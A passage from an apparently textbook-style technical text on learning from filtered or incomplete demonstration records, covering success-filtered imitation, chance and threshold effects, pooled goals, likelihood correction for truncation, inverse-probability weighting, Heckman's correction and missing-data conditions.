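When rewards come only at the end, even the labels may be unnecessary. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared Decision Transformer with plain behaviour cloning on successful trajectories. They used two simulated tasks for a robot arm:

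| Task | Successful trajectories in the data | Success after copying everything | Success after copying successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 244 of 1,500 | 46% | 94% |
| Picking and placing a can | 716 of 3,900 | 45% | 84% |

Copying successes averaged 89% across the two tasks, against 86% for Decision Transformer, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. These are the best scores reached during training, which inflates the results for every method. The data also came from successive versions of an agent as it learned, so the filter probably selected for later, more skilful versions as well as for better actions.

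On nine locomotion datasets, Omori and colleagues kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns. Copying these gave an average score of 78.2, compared with 75.4 for Decision Transformer and 38.7 for copying everything. On one dataset, however, copying everything scored higher than filtering (64.4 compared with 61.1), though both results varied a lot between runs.

Both approaches have difficulty when the best behaviour is spread across several trajectories. Suppose one taxi driver takes a fast route to the city centre and then gets stuck, while another reaches the centre slowly but leaves it quickly. A filter on total journey time may delete both trips, although together they contain a fast route. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that methods that estimate the value of each state can join the two fast halves, while return-conditioned imitation may fail if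 no trajectory in the data followed the combined route.

A record of only successes may also lack information the imitator needs to repeat them. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) trained five kinds of model on 1,000 successful trajectories for each of a set of robot tasks that require memory. None of them solved most of the tasks. The demonstrator had privileged information about the environment, while the models saw only the views from two cameras. That difference may account for some of the failures, because filtering for success does not ensure that the imitator can observe the information the demonstrator used.

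### High returns that were due to luck

Chance in the environment causes a more basic problem. In the gambling task of Paster and colleagues, an agent that imitates the runs with a reward of 1 loses money on average, because it copies the lucky gambles too.

Their result is compatible with Russo's guarantee, which compares the imitator with the original agent. The original agent received a reward of 1 in half of its runs, and the imitator receives it in five sixths, so the imitator is more successful by the filter's criterion, as the theorem requires. But it does not match the filtered record it copied, in which every run received a reward of 1, or an agent that always takes the safe action.

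In 2022, Paster and colleagues also tested return conditioning on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, which involves chance. Return conditioning won at most 57% of games, and increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames made no difference. Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories so that a trajectory's group is independent of chance events in the environment. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 70% for an established method that estimates values.

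*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) proposes another remedy, which conditions the policy on a summary of the future that excludes whatever is due only to the environment's randomness. Such remedies give up some of the simplicity that made imitation attractive. ESPER, for example, needs a good model of the environment's dynamics, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

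Later theory suggests that the problem is mild when there is little randomness. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved that repeated imitation conditioned on goals or returns can come close to optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In some environments with more randomness, however, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a sudden change in how often the agent reaches its goal. Their analysis assumes a finite environment and unlimited data.

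A weak opponent, like good luck, can produce a high return in a game, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes. An earlier method conditions on the worst return that an opponent could force, but it estimates that return accurately only if the game itself has no randomness.

Text generation has deterministic transitions, but a model can still reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. To guard against such lucky guesses, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours questions on which the surviving attempts agree. This also favours questions that the model already answers consistently, whereas the gains in *From Noise to Diversity* came from covering more of the hard questions.

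### Choosing the threshold for success

When rewards are numbers instead of successes and failures, filtering needs a rule for what counts as success. Russo's weighted coin toss, which turns a reward between 0 and 1 into a chance of success, preserves the original objective. Practitioners more often keep the trajectories whose return exceeds a threshold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that when outcomes depend partly on chance, conditioning on a high return favours actions that occasionally do very well over actions that do well on average.

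Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 options, which the original agent picks equally often. One special option pays 0.9 on average, and its payments are rarely far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but most of their payments are close to 0 or 1. Russo varies the shape of these 99 distributions, but the figures below are for a simplified version in which each is a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5.

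| What counts as success | Special option's share after filtering | Imitator's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Coin toss weighted by the reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The special option gives a reward above 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with 30% for each of the others, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them well. But it gives a reward above 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. A filter at 0.99 therefore selects against the best option, and the imitator does worse than the original agent.

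In Russo's formula for this trade-off, the predicted gain from thresholding divided by the gain from the coin toss is the product of two factors. The first is the square root of the ratio between the two action-influences, which grows as the threshold separates the options more sharply. The second is the correlation between the advantages of the actions under the two criteria. If that correlation is negative, sharper separation makes the imitator worse. The guarantee of improvement always applies to the filter's criterion, which may not be the one the designer cares about.

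### Demonstrators with different goals

Imitation can also do harm when the record pools agents with different goals. Suppose half of all drivers want to reach the harbour and half want to reach the station. A left turn leads to the harbour with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the station, while a right turn does the reverse. The harbour drivers all turn left and the station drivers all turn right, so each driver has an 80% chance of reaching their destination. A learner pools the trips, keeps those that ended at the harbour and copies them. Of these trips, 80% were made by harbour drivers who turned left, and 20% by station drivers who turned right but ended up at the harbour. An imitator that turns left 80% of the time reaches the harbour with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, below the original harbour drivers' 0.8.

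In Eysenbach and colleagues' terms, the learner averages the drivers' policies and then reweights the average by outcome. The reweighting can only improve the policy, but the averaging can worsen it by more than the reweighting improves it. In their example, with two equally common tasks and a single choice, the resulting policies get about 13% less reward than the policies that produced the data. They also show that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse each time.

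Russo's guarantee also holds here, because its baseline is the pooled policy. The drivers as a group reach the harbour half the time, and 0.68 improves on that. It is poor only compared with the drivers who were trying to get there.

The damage from pooling depends on whether agents with different goals reach the same states and need different actions there. Pooling can help by providing more data if the goals call for similar actions, and it has no effect if the agents visit different states. This is a reason to expect less damage in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where the state is the text so far, including the problem, so attempts at different problems are in different states. If all the data come from agents pursuing only the goal the learner cares about, there is no averaging across goals.

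When demonstrators pursue several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose dividing the filtered policy by the pooled policy and multiplying the result by the original policy for the chosen goal. In the driver example, the division gives 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for left and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for right. The harbour drivers never turned right, so after the multiplication the policy always turns left, and its chance of reaching the harbour returns to 0.8. In their 2022 experiments, the median improvement over ordinary goal-conditioned imitation was 3% on standard tasks, 149% when they skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the goals. The method requires knowing which goal each demonstrator was pursuing, which a filtered record often doesn't include.

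### Errors in the copy

A real imitator only approximates the filtered policy. Russo proves that its success rate differs from a perfect imitator's by at most √(M × Δ/2). Δ is the extra prediction error, measured as cross-entropy and summed over a successful trajectory. M accounts for distribution shift, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the imitator visits.

In Russo's proof, M is the largest value, across states, of the perfect imitator's visits divided by the visits in successful trajectories. It is large when the imitator often reaches states that the record seldom covers. The paper's main text inverts this ratio, and the value of 4 given earlier for the bridge uses the inverted version. With the ratio from the proof, M is 1 for the bridge, because the imitator reaches no decision point more often than the recorded travellers did.

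In a deterministic environment such as text generation, there is no luck to reproduce, so M is always 1 and the bound has no penalty for distribution shift. Long outputs still require a very small error per token (tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates one at a time). A total excess error of 0.02 guarantees a success rate within 10 percentage points of the perfect imitator's, but in a 1,000-token answer this total is only 0.00002 per token on average.

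### What the imitator does not show about the demonstrator

An accurate copy of the filtered policy predicts the demonstrator's behaviour poorly. For example, a planner who relied on an imitator trained on the clerk's book would expect 50% of travellers to take the road to the bridge, when 80% actually do.

The filtered record does not show what the demonstrator wanted either. If a robot arm moves at random and lifts a cube once in a thousand runs, filtering for success leaves only the lifts. A clumsy arm that was trying to lift the cube could leave a similar record. Whoever wrote the filter chose the criterion for success, and every surviving trajectory meets it whatever the demonstrator's goal was.

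The record also does not contain the failure rate. Four correct solutions to a problem may have come from four attempts or four thousand. Even a developer who has both the underlying and the filtered policy can calculate only ratios of keep rates. To find the failure rate, the developer also needs a count of the attempts that the filter removed.

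## Correcting the likelihood when the filter is known

Suppose the town across the river is deciding whether to repair its bridge. A planner who treats the clerk's book as a record of preferences will misread the effect of any repair. If the bridge were open three quarters of the time instead of one quarter, and travellers kept the same policy, its share of the entries in the book would rise from 50% to 75%. The planner would wrongly conclude that the bridge had become more popular.

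Predicting the record under a different filter requires the underlying policy. A learner inferring the agent's reward also has to remove the filter's term from the log-odds.

The usual way to fit a model is to choose the parameters that make the data most probable. That still works on a filtered record if the learner calculates the probability of each choice given that it was recorded. For the clerk's book, this is the probability that a traveller took the bridge, given that the traveller appears in the book.

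### The corrected likelihood

Let θ stand for whatever the learner is fitting, such as the weights in a reward function or the action probabilities themselves. The model gives each trajectory a probability P_θ(τ) before filtering, and the filter keeps it with probability w(τ). Among the trajectories that pass, the probability of τ is

P(τ | kept, θ) = P_θ(τ) × w(τ) / K(θ), where K(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ′) × w(τ′).

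The sum runs over all possible trajectories, so K(θ) is the probability that a trajectory drawn from the model is kept. The corrected likelihood of a record is the product of the corrected likelihoods of its demonstrations.

Statisticians have used this formula for nearly a century. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to Francis Galton's 1897 study of American trotting horses. A horse qualified for registration by trotting a mile in at most two and a half minutes, and nobody recorded or even counted the slower horses. Galton wanted to estimate the mean and spread of all the running times. In 1931, Ronald Fisher applied maximum likelihood to such data for normally distributed quantities. The density of each observation is the normal density divided by the probability that a normally distributed value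 falls in the recorded range.

For the clerk's book, let p be the probability that a traveller chooses the bridge. A traveller takes the bridge and arrives with probability 0.25p, and takes the road and arrives with probability 1 − p. The total is K = 1 − 0.75p, and the corrected likelihood of 50 arrivals by each route is

(0.25p)⁵⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰ / (1 − 0.75p)¹⁰⁰.

The correction comes entirely from the divisor, which changes with the policy being fitted. It is 0.625 when p is 0.5 and 0.4 when p is 0.8. The keep rates in the numerator contribute a factor of 0.25⁵⁰, which is the same for every p and so has no effect on which p fits best. A learner who includes them but leaves out the divisor, which is the laborious part, gets a best fit of 0.5, the same as if they had ignored the filter. With the divisor included, a fifth of the travellers in the book would have come by the bridge if p were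 0.5, and half if p were 0.8. A book with 50 of each is therefore almost five billion times as probable when p is 0.8 as when p is 0.5.

The learner can drop w(τ) from the numerator only because the clerk's rule doesn't depend on travellers' preferences. When a demonstrator decides what to delete based on their own goal, w depends on θ as well as τ, so it has to stay in the numerator.

### The gradient

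To improve θ step by step, the learner needs to know how the corrected log-likelihood changes with θ. For one demonstration it is

log P_θ(τ) + log w(τ) − log K(θ).

The gradient of the first term, ∇ log P_θ(τ), is the *score* of the trajectory. The second term does not depend on θ. For the third, use the fact that ∇P_θ = P_θ × ∇ log P_θ:

∇ log K(θ) = Σ w(τ′) × ∇P_θ(τ′) / K(θ) = Σ [P_θ(τ′) × w(τ′) / K(θ)] × ∇ log P_θ(τ′).

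The expression in square brackets is the probability of τ′ among the trajectories that the filter would keep if the model were true. The sum is therefore the average score among the model's kept trajectories, and the gradient is

score of the demonstration − average score among kept model trajectories.

Without a filter, the average is taken over all the model's trajectories and equals zero because their probabilities always sum to 1, so only the ordinary gradient remains.

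In the bridge example, let θ be the log-odds of choosing the bridge. The average gradient per entry in the book is then the bridge's share of the entries minus its share of the arrivals predicted by the model. At p = 0.5, the model predicts that 20% of arrivals came by the bridge, but the bridge's share of the entries is 50%. The gradient is 0.3, so the learner raises p until it reaches 0.8, where the two shares are equal.

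### Matching features in maximum entropy models

In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as the number of miles on each kind of road. Write f(τ) for the features of a trajectory and θ for their weights, with the rationality parameter absorbed into θ. In a deterministic environment, P_θ(τ) is exp(θ·f(τ)) divided by its sum Z over all trajectories. Z appears in both the numerator and the divisor of the corrected likelihood, so it cancels:

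P(τ | kept, θ) = w(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Σ w(τ′) exp(θ·f(τ′)).

The gradient is now the demonstration's features minus the average features of the model trajectories that pass the filter. For complete data, Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by making the model's average features equal the demonstrated ones. With a filtered record, the learner has to apply the same filter to the model's trajectories before comparing their average features with the demonstrated ones.

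When the recorder fails with probability 1% at each step and the drivers are indifferent between a 10-step and a 100-step trip, the surviving trips average about 36 steps, while all trips average 55. A learner that compares the 36 with the average of all its model's trips will add a penalty on length until the model's average falls to 36. A learner that first deletes its model's trips at the same 1% rate per step gets an average of 36 without a penalty, so it correctly leaves the weight on length at zero.

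The maximum entropy model is an exponential family, a set of distributions whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of statistics. *Private Statistical Estimation via Truncation* (2025) gives the gradient for any such family as the difference between expected and observed statistics. *Efficient Parameter Estimation of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (2020) covers a closely related discrete case, where each observation is a list of yes-or-no values and only some lists enter the sample. The divisor in that case also sums over only the kept outcomes. The paper proves that the negative log-likelihood is convex by showing that its matrix of second derivatives is a covariance matrix.

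The same argument applies to the formula above, using the covariance of the features among kept trajectories. Any local maximum of the corrected likelihood is therefore a global maximum, though more than one set of weights may attain it. For example, if every trip that passes the filter pays exactly one toll, the likelihood is the same for any weight on tolls. Convexity also depends on a deterministic environment and a reward that is linear in the weights. The step-wise softmax model has no such general guarantee, because its action values depend on the reward in a more complicated way.

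A divisor of the same form also appears when no demonstrations have been deleted. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) use a divisor that sums only over the trajectories an agent's constraints allow. In a deterministic environment with a strict filter, their likelihood is identical to the one corrected for the filter, so a learner needs outside information to know whether the filter deleted the missing trajectories or the agent's constraints ruled them out.

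### Fitting the model step by step

In a random environment, or with the step-wise softmax model, the total probability of being kept usually has no convenient formula. The learner can get it from the backward recursion for keep rates:

1. Propose values for the parameters θ.
2. Compute the policy π_θ(a|s) of an agent with those parameters.
3. Starting from the final states, work backwards to find k(s, a) and k(s) under that policy. The average of k over the starting states is K(θ).
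4. Evaluate the corrected log-likelihood by adding up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions and subtracting log K(θ) once for each demonstration.
5. Update θ in the direction of the gradient and return to step 2, stopping when the likelihood no longer improves.

Step 3 belongs inside the loop because the keep rates change with the proposed policy.

To estimate the average score in step 5, the learner can simulate ordinary runs and discard those that fail the filter. If there are few enough states to list, it can instead use the h-transform again, simulating with the filtered policy π⁺ and the filtered transitions T⁺ so that every run passes.

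Calculating K(θ) also requires knowing how often trajectories start in each state before filtering. A learner without this information can instead subtract log k(s₀) in step 4, where s₀ is each demonstration's starting state. Economists have an equivalent method, conditional maximum likelihood, which conditions on the circumstances each person faced. According to Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, its estimates still converge on the true values as data accumulate, but are less efficient than those from the full likelihood.

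The lost efficiency comes from ignoring how many trajectories of each kind got through. KIPAC warns that astronomers lose information in a similar way if they only adjust the distribution of each detected cluster's measurements and ignore how few clusters of that mass were detected. With taxis, if a district is known to be busy but few recorded trips start there, its drivers probably do something that the filter removes. Using that evidence requires a fairly accurate idea of the hidden population, and KIPAC cautions that a vague or very flexible guess is not enough.

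### The bridge estimate

The corrected likelihood of the clerk's book is highest where the model's predicted share of arrivals by the bridge, 0.25p/(1 − 0.75p), equals the observed 0.5. This happens at p = 0.8, the true value.

With only a hundred entries, the estimate is uncertain. The observed log-odds of bridge to road are 0, with a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.39. Subtracting the filter's term of −1.39 shifts the interval to between 0.99 and 1.78, or about 0.73 to 0.855 as probabilities. A complete record of all 250 travellers would have given an interval of 0.75 to 0.845. Losing 150 travellers, more than half the data, widens the interval surprisingly little.

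A count of departures would make up even that loss. If somebody at the start had counted 250 travellers, the 150 who never arrived must all have taken the bridge, since everyone who takes the road arrives. In general, when N trajectories began and n were kept, the likelihood is multiplied by a factor proportional to K(θ)ⁿ × (1 − K(θ))ᴺ⁻ⁿ. In this example the result is proportional to p²⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰, the likelihood of the complete record.

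The interval assumes that the bridge is open exactly 25% of the time. If it were open 20% of the time, the estimate from the same book would be 0.83, and at 30% it would be 0.77. More entries would not reduce this error, because the fraction of time the bridge is open has to come from another source, such as the bridge keeper's log.

### Weighting by the inverse of the keep rate

The estimate of 0.8 also follows from a simpler calculation. Only one in four travellers who take the bridge gets through, so each arrival by the bridge counts as four departures, while each arrival by the road counts as one. This gives 50 × 4 = 200 departures by the bridge and 50 × 1 = 50 by the road, so the estimated share of travellers who chose the bridge is 200/250 = 0.8.

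Inverse-probability weighting divides each action's count in the record by k(s, a), the probability that the filter keeps action a in state s. The expected count is proportional to π(a|s) × k(s, a), so the result is proportional to π(a|s) in expectation. If every trajectory has some chance of surviving, the learner can also weight each recorded trajectory τ by 1/w(τ), where w(τ) is its probability of surviving.

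Suppose, for example, that the reviewer of reckless runs is inattentive and lets a fifth of them through. As before, the agent picks A or B equally often and is then reckless 10% of the time after A and 70% after B. In a thousand runs, the expected numbers are:

| Run | Before filtering | In the record | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then careful | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| A, then reckless | 50 | 10 | 50 |
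| B, then careful | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| B, then reckless | 350 | 70 | 350 |

Counting each surviving reckless run five times restores the original proportions for both the first choice and the second. If the reviewer had caught every reckless run, there would be none left to count, and the weighted record would still contain three times as many runs with A as with B. A reviewer who lets a known fraction of bad runs through at random therefore leaves a much more informative record than one who catches them all.

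Weighting whole trajectories fails for the clerk's book because the clerk keeps all arrivals and no failures, so each entry gets a weight of 1 and the estimate doesn't change. Weighting by the choice works because some travellers who chose the bridge did arrive. In longer trajectories, k(s, a) depends on the agent's later behaviour, so the learner has to estimate the last decision first and work backwards.

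The corrected likelihood does not automatically solve the problem of zero keep rates either. If the reviewer catches every reckless run and the learner lets every action probability vary freely, two different agents fit the record equally well: one that picks A and B equally often and is frequently reckless, and one that picks A three times as often as B and is never reckless.

A model that links the unseen actions to the seen ones can do better. Suppose three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and an editor deletes every trip by the fastest. Of the trips left in the record, 73% use the 20-minute route and 27% the 30-minute one. Under a softmax model in which only time matters, that split means a ten-minute difference changes the log-odds by 1, so drivers took the fastest route on about two thirds of all trips. Weighting the recorded trips could not produce that figure, because none of them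 use the fastest route. But the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that only time matters. If drivers also find the fastest route frightening, the record would not show it.

Weighting is more dependable than the corrected likelihood when the model is wrong but all the keep rates are positive. The weighted data resemble the complete data, so a simplified model fitted to them will approximate the one that the complete data would have given. Maximising the corrected likelihood instead selects the model that best describes the kept data, and depends on the model's form to describe the data that were removed.

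### Choice-based samples and the logit result

Economists met this problem in travel surveys. If few people take the train, a random sample of households contains hardly any rail passengers, so it is cheaper to interview people at the station. A person's chance of being sampled then depends on the choice the researchers want to explain. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, gave the standard weighting estimator, which multiplies each person's contribution to the log-likelihood by the inverse of their keep rate. Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, showed that maximising a "pseudo-likelihood", without these weights, also gives consistent estimates.

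Bierlaire and colleagues write the probability of a sampled choice in the same form as the corrected likelihood, with the keep rate times the choice probability divided by the sum of these products over the options. They note that the keep rate can depend on the unknown parameters. If researchers interview a fixed number of rail passengers, the chance of picking any one of them depends on how many there are, which is part of what the model is meant to predict. If the researchers know each option's share of the population, they can calculate the keep rates directly.

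The widely used logit model, which is the step-wise softmax applied to a single choice, needs no correction for most of its parameters. In this model, the value of each option is a constant for that option plus a weighted sum of attributes such as time and cost. The filter adds log k to each option's value. If k depends only on which option the person chose, the fitted constants absorb log k, and the attribute weights are still estimated correctly. Suppose the bridge charges a toll that varies from day to day, while its chance of being open stays the same. A logit model fitted to the clerk's book would correctly estimate how strongly travellers react to the toll, but would understate their general liking for the bridge by 1.39.

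This result holds only if the model has a separate constant for every option, which reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning often lack, and if keep rates do not vary with the attributes. The faulty recorder violates the second condition because it loses more of the long trips, so the estimated weight on length absorbs its whole effect.

The result can also fail when options resemble each other in ways the attributes do not capture. Bierlaire and colleagues tested this on a synthetic population of 507,600 Swiss travellers choosing between an ordinary train, a car and a planned high-speed train called Swissmetro. They generated the choices from a nested logit model, a variant of logit that groups similar options, here the ordinary train and the car. They then drew 100 samples of 5,000 people each. Train passengers made up 60% of each sample but only 13.4% of the population, so they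 were almost 14 times as likely to be sampled as Swissmetro passengers. When they ignored the sampling, most of the estimates differed significantly from the true values, including estimates of parameters other than the constants. An estimator with an extra term for the sampling recovered every parameter except one constant.

### Heckman's correction

The methods so far assume that the learner knows the keep rates. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) shows how to estimate them and correct an ordinary regression in two steps, and applies the method to women's labour supply. An economist studying what determines women's wages sees wages only for the women who work. An unmeasured trait such as ambition may raise both a woman's wage and her chance of working. If so, working women earn more than similar women who stay at home would earn if they worked.

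Heckman treated this as the familiar mistake of leaving a variable out of a regression. If the unmeasured influences on wages and on working follow a joint normal distribution, their effect on the average observed wage is proportional to

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the woman's probability of working and φ is the standard normal density. λ is 0.20 for a woman with a 90% chance of working, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. The economist first estimates each woman's chance of working from a sample that includes those who don't, then adds λ to the wage regression as an extra variable. λ plays a role similar to that of the average score among kept trajectories, since both measure what the filter alone would do to the data.

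The first step needs some information about the missing cases, so it can't be done with only a folder of successful demonstrations. A log that records the starting conditions of every run and marks the deleted ones would be enough, even if the deleted runs are gone. The normality assumption is also hard to check, because it concerns wages that nobody observed.

### How much data the correction needs

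Fisher's method was known to give the right answer with unlimited data, but its accuracy with a realistic amount was unknown. Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues settled this for normal distributions in any number of dimensions d. Their learner can check whether the filter would keep any given point. The set of kept points can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as its probability under the true distribution is at least some fixed value, such as 1%. The number of samples needed for an error of ε then grows roughly as d²/ε², the same rate as with complete data, and the computing time is polynomial.

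Their algorithm follows the gradient derived above. At each step, it draws points from the current model until one passes the filter, then compares that point's statistics with those of a real observation. The learner never needs a formula for the filter, so a team that removed bad robot runs with a long, messy script could apply the same script to simulated runs.

The algorithm starts from the mean and covariance of the filtered sample and searches only among parameters under which the filter keeps a reasonable share of the data. Outside that region, simulated samples would rarely pass the filter, and the likelihood could be almost flat.

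*Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to linear regression, where the keep rate varies from case to case. The method requires only that a kind of average of the keep rates is not too small, and it still converges when the filter removes 99% of the observations. With k coefficients and n observations, the error shrinks in proportion to √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor. However, the error bound also contains a polynomial in 1/a, where a is the minimum average keep rate, so a harsh filter can greatly increase the amount of data needed.

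Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, note that some minimum keep rate is necessary even when the learner knows the filter exactly. An example from Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues shows how hard the task can be even when the keep rate is well above that minimum. They plot a thousand points from each of two very different normal distributions, one centred at (0, 1) and the other at (0, 0) with four times the variance. A filter keeps only the points in a small square, which contains about 9% of the first distribution and 2% of the second. The two plots look so similar that they invite readers to guess which is which.

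These guarantees concern normal distributions and linear regression, not agents in Markov decision processes. Lee and colleagues list later results for other exponential families, but these require conditions suited to smooth, continuous data, and trajectories are often discrete. Convexity carries over most directly to the maximum entropy model. The guarantees also assume a correctly specified model and independent observations. A driver with habits, like the walker described by Laidlaw and Dragan, would violate the independence assumption.

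### Cost and variance

An imitator needs only the record, whereas the corrected likelihood also needs the filter and the environment's dynamics. The dynamics must be accurate for the behaviour that the record lacks. If the filter removed every run with a skid, the learner must still calculate how often a car that takes a wet corner at speed will skid, and whether it recovers. That knowledge has to come from a simulator, a physical model or separate tests. This is a serious objection for robots in messy surroundings, but a much weaker one for text generation, where transitions are deterministic and a developer can sample as many unfiltered answers as the budget allows. However, a developer who can sample the original model already has its policy and doesn't need to infer it.

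Simulation adds computation. If the filter keeps 1% of the model's trajectories, the learner needs about 100 simulated runs to get one survivor, and it needs new survivors every time the parameters change. Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method. To guarantee a fast algorithm, they also assume that the kept values form a limited number of intervals, which allows faster sampling. The backward recursion avoids the discarded runs, but only when the states are few enough to list or the learner can approximate the keep rates well.

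Estimates are also unstable for actions that the filter rarely keeps. Suppose an agent takes a certain action in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the filter keeps 1% of those 200 runs and all of the other 800. On average, two of the 200 survive, and weighting counts each as 100 runs. If two survive, the estimated probability of the action is 20%, which is correct. But about one time in seven none survive and the estimate is zero. About as often, four or more survive and the estimate is at least 33%. The corrected likelihood has the same problem if the action probabilities are free to vary, because it then gives the same answer as weighting.

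A learner can limit the weight of any single run, which makes the estimate less variable but moves it closer to the uncorrected one. It can instead fit a reward with few parameters, so that evidence from well-recorded choices helps to estimate the others. The second option is often better, but it makes the estimate for the rare action depend on the model, as in the example of the three routes.

For mild filters, the correction may not be worth the effort. A filter that keeps one option at a rate of 0.495 and another at 0.505 shifts the log-odds between them by only 0.02. An estimate of the log-odds from 100 roughly even choices has a standard error of about 0.2, and reducing that error to the size of the bias would take about 10,000 choices.

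## Demonstrations with gaps or missing endings

When a filter deletes whole trajectories, the learner divides by the probability that a trajectory passes. A recording that breaks off, because a camera's battery ran out or a taxi drove into a tunnel, needs a different correction. The run is still in the data, so there is no such probability to divide by. Instead, the learner sums the probabilities of all the ways the unseen part could have gone.

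### Summing over the unseen part

Write Y for the part of a trajectory that the learner sees and Z for the part it doesn't. The likelihood of the seen part is

P_θ(Y) = Σ P_θ(Y, Z),

summing over every Z that would complete the trajectory.

Suppose again that an agent picks A or B equally often and is then reckless 10% of the time after A and 70% of the time after B. If every recording stops after the first action, the probability that a recording shows A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, because careful and reckless runs are both kept. If a reviewer has also deleted every reckless run, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by the keep rate of 0.6, which is 0.75, as before. A learner that finds A in three quarters of its recordings should therefore infer a preference for A if the recordings were only cut short, but no preference if the reckless runs were also deleted.

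When only the ending of a demonstration is missing, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so the likelihood is the product of the factors for the observed steps. A gap in the middle is harder to handle, because the state where the agent reappears is evidence about what it did during the gap.

Suppose 100 taxis leave a rank by either the motorway or the back streets, but their GPS signals drop immediately, so the data don't show which route each driver chose. Because of diversions, 90% of the taxis on the motorway next appear at the harbour, compared with 30% of those on the back streets. The others next appear at the station. If a share p of the drivers take the motorway, a taxi reappears at the harbour with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p). If 66 of the 100 taxis reappear there, the best estimate of p is 0.6.

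### When the reason for the gap matters

This sum leaves out why the learner could not see Z. To include it, let g(Y, Z) be the probability that the recording process hides exactly this part of the trajectory. Each term in the sum becomes P_θ(Y, Z) × g(Y, Z). If g depends only on what the learner saw, it is the same for every Z and factors out of the sum. If g also does not depend on θ, it does not affect which θ fits best.

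Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave these two conditions for ignoring the process behind missing data when using a likelihood. He called the data "missing at random" if they meet the condition on Z, and the parameters of the process "distinct" if they meet the condition on θ. He described these as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain that researchers have used "missing at random" inconsistently. The phrase is easy to misread as requiring gaps to be equally common in all kinds of run.

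Suppose a technician stops recording after the first action in 10% of the runs that begin with A and 80% of those that begin with B. The decision to stop depends only on an action already in the record, so the learner can ignore how the technician makes it. In a thousand runs, 500 begin with A and 500 with B, and the record contains all of these first actions. It also contains the second action for 450 of the runs that begin with A and 100 of those that begin with B. On average, 10% of the recorded second actions after A and 70% of those after B are reckless, which matches the agent's policy.

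The missing endings do bias the learner's estimates, however, if it discards incomplete runs. It is then left with 450 runs with A and 100 with B, and concludes that the agent picks A 82% of the time. It also estimates the overall rate of recklessness at 21%, when the true figure is 40%. Discarding the incomplete runs turns censoring into truncation, so the learner has itself filtered the data.

A missing ending is also misleading when the decision to stop depended on what came next. Suppose an agent chooses A in 500 runs and B in another 500, and a reviewer cuts each recording just before a reckless second action. All the second actions left in the record are careful, so a learner that ignores why the recordings were cut concludes that the agent is never reckless. A learner that accounts for this rule can count each missing ending as a reckless action, which gives 50 after A and 350 after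 B. Both learners correctly infer that the agent chooses A and B equally often, because every recording still includes the first choice. If the reviewer had deleted the reckless runs instead, 450 runs with A and 150 with B would remain, and A would seem three times as common as B. A team that has to remove unsafe behaviour from a log therefore distorts the data less by cutting runs short than by deleting them.

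Many real gaps violate Rubin's condition on Z in a way that can help the learner. A taxi in a tunnel loses its signal because it is in the tunnel, so the gap depends on the unseen route. If only tunnels block the signal, the learner can rule out every completion that stays above ground. A sum over all completions that ignores the cause of the gap would give weight to streets where the taxi would have kept its signal.

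The condition on θ fails, for example, if the drivers who care most about speed also tend to switch off their trackers. The frequency of gaps is then evidence about the reward, and a learner that ignores the process causing the gaps loses that evidence. But using it requires a model of who switches off their tracker and when. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017) warn in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* that such models can be hard to build and that data often determine their parameters poorly.

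### Alternating between the gap and the reward

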